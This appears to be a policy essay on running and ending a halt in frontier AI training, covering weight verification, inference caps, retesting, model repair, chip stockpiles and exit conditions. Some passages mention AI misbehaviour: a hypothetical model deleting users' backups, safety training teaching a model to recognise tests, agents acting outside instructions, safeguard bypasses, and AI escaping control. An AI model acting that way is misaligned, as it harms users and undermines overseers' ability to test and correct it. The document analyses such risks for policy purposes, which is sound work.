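The list would help to catch modified models. Filters and permissions may not work properly on a model that someone has retrained to get around them, but checking its weights would show that it was no longer the approved version. Google sells hardware that can run such checks, but in May none of the four providers offered them for ordinary requests to its models. Ansari expects that offering them will take two to three years.

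Approving uses is harder than approving models, because the same request can serve different purposes. A short list of forbidden uses, such as mass surveillance or launching weapons without human approval, would be easier to enforce against companies, but the governments that wrote the list could exempt themselves.

### Caps on inference

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues for stopping before anyone builds superintelligence and would limit inference as well as training. The chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes hard limits of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation that goes into any model output and 10^20 FLOP a second on the speed at which any system runs. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP a second. Aguirre also gives an example of how a government could introduce the limits,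 starting with a pause.

A system running the hypothetical 500-billion-weight model at the speed limit could write 100 million tokens a second, since each token needs about 10^12 FLOP. That would take 250,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that speed, many copies of the model working in parallel could complete a thousand hacking attempts of 50 million tokens each in about eight minutes. The training limit is a thousand times the MIRI treaty's ceiling.

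The caps would therefore do very little about the misuse of existing models. Aguirre intends them mainly to prevent runaway progress to superintelligence, and relies on liability, licensing and safety rules for less extreme systems. Aguirre also concedes that compute is a crude stand-in for capability and that the limits may have to fall as algorithms improve. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as one system, because almost any swarm of cooperating agents would be legal if each agent counted separately.

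Aguirre would build the limits into hardware. Chips could block connections to chips outside an approved group, which would limit the size of a system. They could also stop after a set amount of computation unless a regulator renewed their license. Such licenses carry the same risk of abuse as the compulsory chip updates in the previous section.

A much lower cap on tokens per task could reduce ordinary misuse. If nobody could use more than 2.5 million tokens on a task, the best models' time horizon in AISI's hacking tests would fall from about 14 hours to 2. But a user could save the agent's notes and continue in a new task, so the cap would have to apply to an account's total use over weeks or months. It would also prevent defenders from running long searches for flaws, so giving verified customers a higher cap seems better than setting one low cap for everyone.

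A cap on the total number of agents would address accidents more directly, because fewer agents make fewer mistakes. But it would also take away much of people's freedom to keep using AI, which halting only training is supposed to preserve. A cap makes most sense as an emergency measure if accidents start to rise quickly.

### Testing old models again

Regulators would have to test the same models repeatedly during a halt, because finished models can do more with a larger inference budget and better tools. Caparelli Piochi proposes tests that take that budget into account.

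Each test's budget should match what an attacker could afford by the next test. If the price of agent work fell in line with the recent 1.8-fold yearly gain in efficiency, an attacker who can buy 50 million tokens now could buy 90 million in a year and about 290 million in three. In that case, an annual test should use at least 90 million tokens now, and more if scores are still rising. Regulators should also retest whenever much better agent software appears.

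They also have to decide beforehand what result would lead to action. Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos 5.2 show why this is difficult. Teams of experts worked on hard scientific problems with the model, and graders estimated that the results would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, asks what number would have crossed Anthropic's higher threshold. Unless that number is set in advance, a series of small increases can pass unnoticed.

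If an old model failed a new test, the regulator could move it to a more restricted tier or require stronger filters. Neither is possible for an open-weight model, but hospitals, DNA suppliers and software maintainers would at least have a warning.

### Repairing a model whose weights may not change

Suppose researchers discover a year into a halt that a widely used model sometimes deletes users' backups to save space. Under a complete halt, the developer couldn't retrain the model to fix this.

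Adding an outside filter is the quickest fix. After the Amazon report in June, Anthropic trained a new filter in less than three weeks without changing the main model. But filters are trained models, so a literal ban on training would forbid this fix. The halt would need to exempt small models that can only classify requests and answers.

Filters work best when the harmful request or answer is easy to recognize. A command that deletes a backup looks the same whether or not the user asked for it, so a permission check would help more than a filter. If a fault affects the model's judgment in general, it may appear in too many forms for either safeguard to catch.

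Allowing a small amount of safety training could address such faults, since fine-tuning takes little compute. A regulator could approve the training data, limit the total compute for all repairs, and compare the model's abilities before and after training.

That comparison can't detect small improvements. On a test of 500 tasks where the model succeeds about half the time, chance alone can change the score by about six points from one run to the next. A company could add a few points with each repair without any single comparison exceeding that margin, so regulators should compare each new version with the original model rather than the previous one. Safety training can also teach a model to recognize tests instead of behaving better, so a repair should count as successful only after monitoring confirms it in real use.

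Withdrawing the model always works for copies on company servers, and the June order showed that it takes only hours. But it also cuts off everyone who was using the model properly. A company can limit this disruption by sending only the affected kind of request to an older model, as Fable's safeguards do, so governments should keep some older models approved and ready to use, even if few people choose them.

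The severity of a fault should determine the first response. For a minor fault, a filter or a permission check is enough until the developer has made an approved repair. If a fault could cause a catastrophe, the company should withdraw the model and restore it after outsiders have tested the repair. Anthropic's draft scale already allows a higher rating for a bypass that the company can't fix soon. If a halt didn't allow safety training, many more faults would be impossible to fix soon, and governments would have to withdraw models more often. Avoiding those withdrawals seems worth the small risk that a developer will disguise a capability improvement as safety training.

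### Which safeguards address which harms?

| Harm | Most useful safeguards | What they would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks using company-run models | Tiers, filters, customer checks, limits per account | Stolen accounts; attacks that look like defensive work |
| Help with biological weapons | Wide filters, approved access for professionals, longer logs | Malicious experts with approved access; patient users who avoid the filters |
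| Agents acting outside their instructions | Permissions, sandboxes, incident reports, safety training | Faults that look like normal work |
| Surveillance and other state misuse | Forbidden uses, published access rules | Governments that run their own models or exempt themselves |
| Theft of weights | Limits on outgoing data, fewer copies, independent security tests | The most capable states; trusted insiders |
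| Misuse of open-weight models | Tests before release, limits on what developers may publish | Every copy that people have already downloaded |
| New abilities from larger budgets and better tools | Repeated testing, limits per account | Abilities that nobody thought to test |

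## What would happen when training resumed?

During a training halt, AI companies could use the income from existing models to keep buying chips, then switch those chips to training on the day the halt ended or broke down. Danger could therefore build up during a halt, and the longer it lasted, the larger the jump might be when training resumed.

### How large the stockpile could become

Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total computing power grows at the same rate, it will be about 6 times as large (2.5 × 2.5) after two years. The developer in the first section's example, which needed 29 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP, could then finish that run in less than five days or do one six times as large in the same 29 days.

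The example makes three assumptions:

- Total computing power grows as fast as sales do. This is roughly true at present. Li put the growth of the total at 2.6-fold in a year, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it tripled in 2025.
- The halt doesn't change how many chips people buy.
- When the halt ends, companies return the same share of their chips to training as before.

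Chip sales may well grow more slowly. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, although they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips. But the stockpile would keep growing even if annual sales stayed flat. If it grew 2.6-fold last year, the chips added that year make up about 62 percent of it, and two more years of the same sales would bring it to about 2.2 times today's level.

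A single developer's computing power could grow by a larger factor than the world's total. OpenAI's has recently grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate it would be 16 times larger after two years. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, so they could also expand by outbidding other users for existing chips.

Without a halt, companies would also have bought many of these chips. But they would have trained several generations of models on them, and faults in each generation would have given some warning about the next. After a halt, companies could put the whole increase into one model.

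### "Dry tinder"

The AI Futures Project has the same worry about its own proposal, Plan A, and calls the unused potential "dry tinder". In *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out the plan, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Countries keep building chips in the meantime, partly because extra compute could make AI safer. For instance, developers could use very large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones whose reasoning people can't read.

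Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes how fast an intelligence explosion could be if the agreement failed. Under Plan A, the world's AI compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 (5^2 = 25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (5^4 = 625 times faster). By the same rule, the sixfold stockpile from a two-year halt would shorten a year-long explosion to a little over three months.

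More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start such an explosion. Each might be tempted to go first, fearing that another would secretly start one.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI development would have been without the agreement. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion were already 99 percent likely to cause human extinction, making it faster could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10 percent, the stockpile could create a danger that would not otherwise have existed. A faster explosion may not be more dangerous, however, if people have learned much more about alignment by the time it starts.

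One of Plan A's authors accepts that a pause can leave the world worse off if it comes too early or if governments manage it badly. Such a pause could use up political support and a careful country's lead while chips accumulate, without making later models safer. The author puts the chance of a great future at 95 percent with a well-run ten-year version of Plan A, 50 percent with ten years of crude compute caps that make no exception for safety research, and 20 percent with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, but if they are roughly right, even a badly designed slowdown would probably help.

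### Ways to limit the jump

The most direct answer is to stop the chip stockpile from growing. Forethought suggests banning new AI chips and chip factories, and letting capabilities increase slowly through better software. Governments can permit more chips later, but reversing a chip buildup would require them to destroy valuable property. However, better software may produce models that are harder to understand, and secret projects can steal software more easily than chips.

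A ban on new chips would also limit the use of existing models, which separating training from use is meant to protect. Customers would get no added supply beyond the chips freed from training, and prices would probably rise. In a halt of a few months, the ban would prevent only a small stockpile of chips, which seems too little to justify these effects. In a halt of many years, some limit on chips looks hard to avoid.

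Governments could instead allow only new chips that are poor at training, such as the H20. If all the new chips in the two-year example had 15 percent of the usual arithmetic speed, as the H20 does compared with the H200, total arithmetic capacity would grow about 1.8-fold (1 + 5.25 × 0.15) rather than sixfold. Such chips could still produce rollouts for reinforcement learning, so the restriction would limit pretraining more. Chips with one model's weights built into their circuits would be safer still, because they could not run any other model, but repairing that model would require replacing the chips.

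Plan A proposes making sure that the chips are destroyed if the agreement ends, an arrangement it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put its new data centers in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. If either side cheated, the other could stop sending the messages and destroy the data centers.

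Forethought doubts that this would work. A delay of several days could be too long if an intelligence explosion took only a week, and a cheater might already have copied its new model elsewhere. Even a country that detected cheating in time might not act. The same fear of retaliation that prevents nuclear attacks would discourage it from destroying its rival's data centers, because it would then lose its own.

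China would have a particular reason to hesitate before bombing the data centers. Both countries would keep a protected reserve of chips in proportion to what they had before the agreement. By 2040, China would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much if both had only their reserves. Forethought suggests preventing this hesitation by letting AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval. But then no one could stop an attack after a false alarm, and the inspection methods described earlier are still likely to produce false alarms.

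### A gradual restart

Governments could also raise the training ceiling in steps, testing the models from each step before allowing the next. Where the ceiling starts matters because a limit on compute doesn't stop progress in algorithms and data, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. At the pace quoted earlier, a doubling every nine months, algorithms would become about 6.3 times more efficient in two years. With six times as many chips as well, the possible jump would be about 40-fold.

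Suppose the largest run before the halt used 10^26 FLOP. If governments allowed runs of that size again, the first new model would perform like one trained with 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP today. To restart at the old level of capability, they would have to set the first ceiling at about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If they then doubled the ceiling every six months, it would return to 10^26 after 16 months. Developers could not use the whole sixfold stockpile until 16 months after that.

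This pace would give testers time to examine each generation, but inspections would have to continue for almost three years after the halt officially ended. The pace is also based on developers discovering better algorithms at the usual rate during the halt. A halt that restricted experiments and the use of AI for AI research would probably slow those discoveries, so the ceiling could start higher.

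Plan A would let companies research new algorithms if they published them, while an international body decided which were too dangerous to use. Publication would show governments what a cheater might do, but it would also give every cheater forbidden methods to try immediately.

### What safety researchers could do without new models

Much safety research needs only finished models. In interpretability, researchers try to identify the concepts a model uses and show how those concepts lead to its outputs. This would be easier if the model didn't change for several years, because findings would not go out of date with each release. Finke also describes a more ambitious proposal to extract the algorithms a model has learned and prove mathematically that they meet safety requirements. It is unclear whether anyone can do this for a large model.

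Researchers can also look for ways around existing safeguards. Finke describes a test in which people with strong incentives spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. This work requires a model and many determined testers, but no training. Researchers can also repeat past incidents with varied details, as AISI did, and develop better monitors, sandboxes and permission checks without training a model.

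Other questions require training, such as whether a new training method produces honest models. The MIRI treaty's post-training allowance would permit many small experiments, which might be enough to reject the worst ideas. But small experiments could not show whether a method that works on today's models would also work on much stronger ones.

Plan A, quoted above, compares an early pause to studying AI safety for years before the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was invented. Researchers would have had to discard most of their results. Plan A therefore lets capabilities grow slowly and uses the better models for safety research. This argument is strongest against a halt of a decade or more. During a shorter halt, researchers would be unlikely to run out of problems to study in existing models, and chips no longer needed for training could run many more copies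 of those models to help with the research.

### Deciding when to end a halt

Past treaties offer little guidance on when a halt has achieved its purpose. Finke reviewed nuclear, biological, naval and environmental agreements and found none with conditions for ending it once it had succeeded. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied member can leave. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, had no time limit, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002 under a clause about "extraordinary events".

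Finke rates several possible conditions for relaxing a limit on AI training. "Accuracy" here means how well a condition reflects whether the danger has really fallen:

| Condition | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Respect for sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
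| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

Counting incidents seems less useful than its rating suggests. During a halt, incidents would involve only existing models, so a year with few incidents would be little evidence that stronger models are safe. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could also deliberately cause an incident. Progress in safety is a better guide, but experts don't yet agree on how much is enough. Scher and colleagues would require, among other things, an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work.

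Finke recommends a term of five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the member states could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data center. Finke would include the withdrawal clause only if some countries outside the agreement could catch up.

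The plan would helpfully let governments stop training before they settled the hardest question. But a state that wanted to resume could reject every proposed condition and then refuse to extend the halt. Companies that expected this could spend the five years preparing. If the world's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, there would be almost 100 times as much by the end. A fixed-term agreement therefore needs to include a limit on chips or a gradual restart from the outset, so that the restrictions don't all end at once if governments fail to agree.

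### Three months, one year or ten

The best way to end a halt depends on how long it lasts. The table shows how much AI compute would grow if the 2.5-fold trend continued:

| Length | Who favors a delay of about this length | What people could do with the time | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | Amodei, as a wait before a new model helps build others | Test the model, repair software flaws it finds, tighten security | 16–25% |
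| One year | Larsen and Dean, as a first step | Run longer safety trials, build inspection equipment, negotiate | 2.5-fold |
| Ten years | Authors of Plan A; MIRI would accept decades | Try several approaches to alignment, set up lasting institutions | About 9,500-fold |

Three months can be enough for a specific repair. PHP's maintainers and their partners prepared their patches in two months. But three months is too short to pass most laws, and a biology trial like the one described earlier would take up most of that time. The stockpile would be small, though, so governments could probably ignore it.

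The one-year delay would come from the cap that Larsen and Dean propose, not from a complete halt. Plan A, which they helped write, would take much longer. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year." A decade would give researchers time to try another approach if one failed.

Delay would also give an agreement time to fail. Plan A estimates a roughly 50 percent chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years, which is nearly 7 percent a year if the risk is constant. Each year of delay would also make a breakdown more dangerous because there would be more chips.

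The 9,500-fold figure almost certainly overstates the growth, unless AI transforms the economy. Chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so spending on them would have to almost double annually to sustain 2.5-fold annual growth. Epoch AI estimated in May that yearly spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion, nearly 1 percent of the world economy. If that spending almost doubled every year, it would equal the size of today's world economy in about seven years.

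### The cost of waiting

Companies that have promised to pay for large amounts of compute would have a reason to push to end the halt early. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic has also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent one of xAI's data centers and part of another. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending.

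The companies that own the data centers are under financial pressure too. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

A halt might initially make AI companies more profitable, because they could sell the compute they now use for research. If customers wanted all of it, the companies could afford to wait for training to resume. If demand fell short, prices would fall while chip bills stayed the same, and training a better model would look like the obvious way to win customers back. Lobbying by chip makers can also change policy. Forethought cites Nvidia's success in getting the US government to lift export controls on its chips.

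A company with the best existing model might instead want to prolong the halt, even after stronger models became safe to build, because the halt could keep competitors from legally surpassing it for years. Companies on both sides would probably fund research, advise governments and supply experts to whatever body set the exit conditions. That body's members should therefore have no financial stake in AI companies, and it should publish the evidence for each decision to raise the limit or keep it in place.
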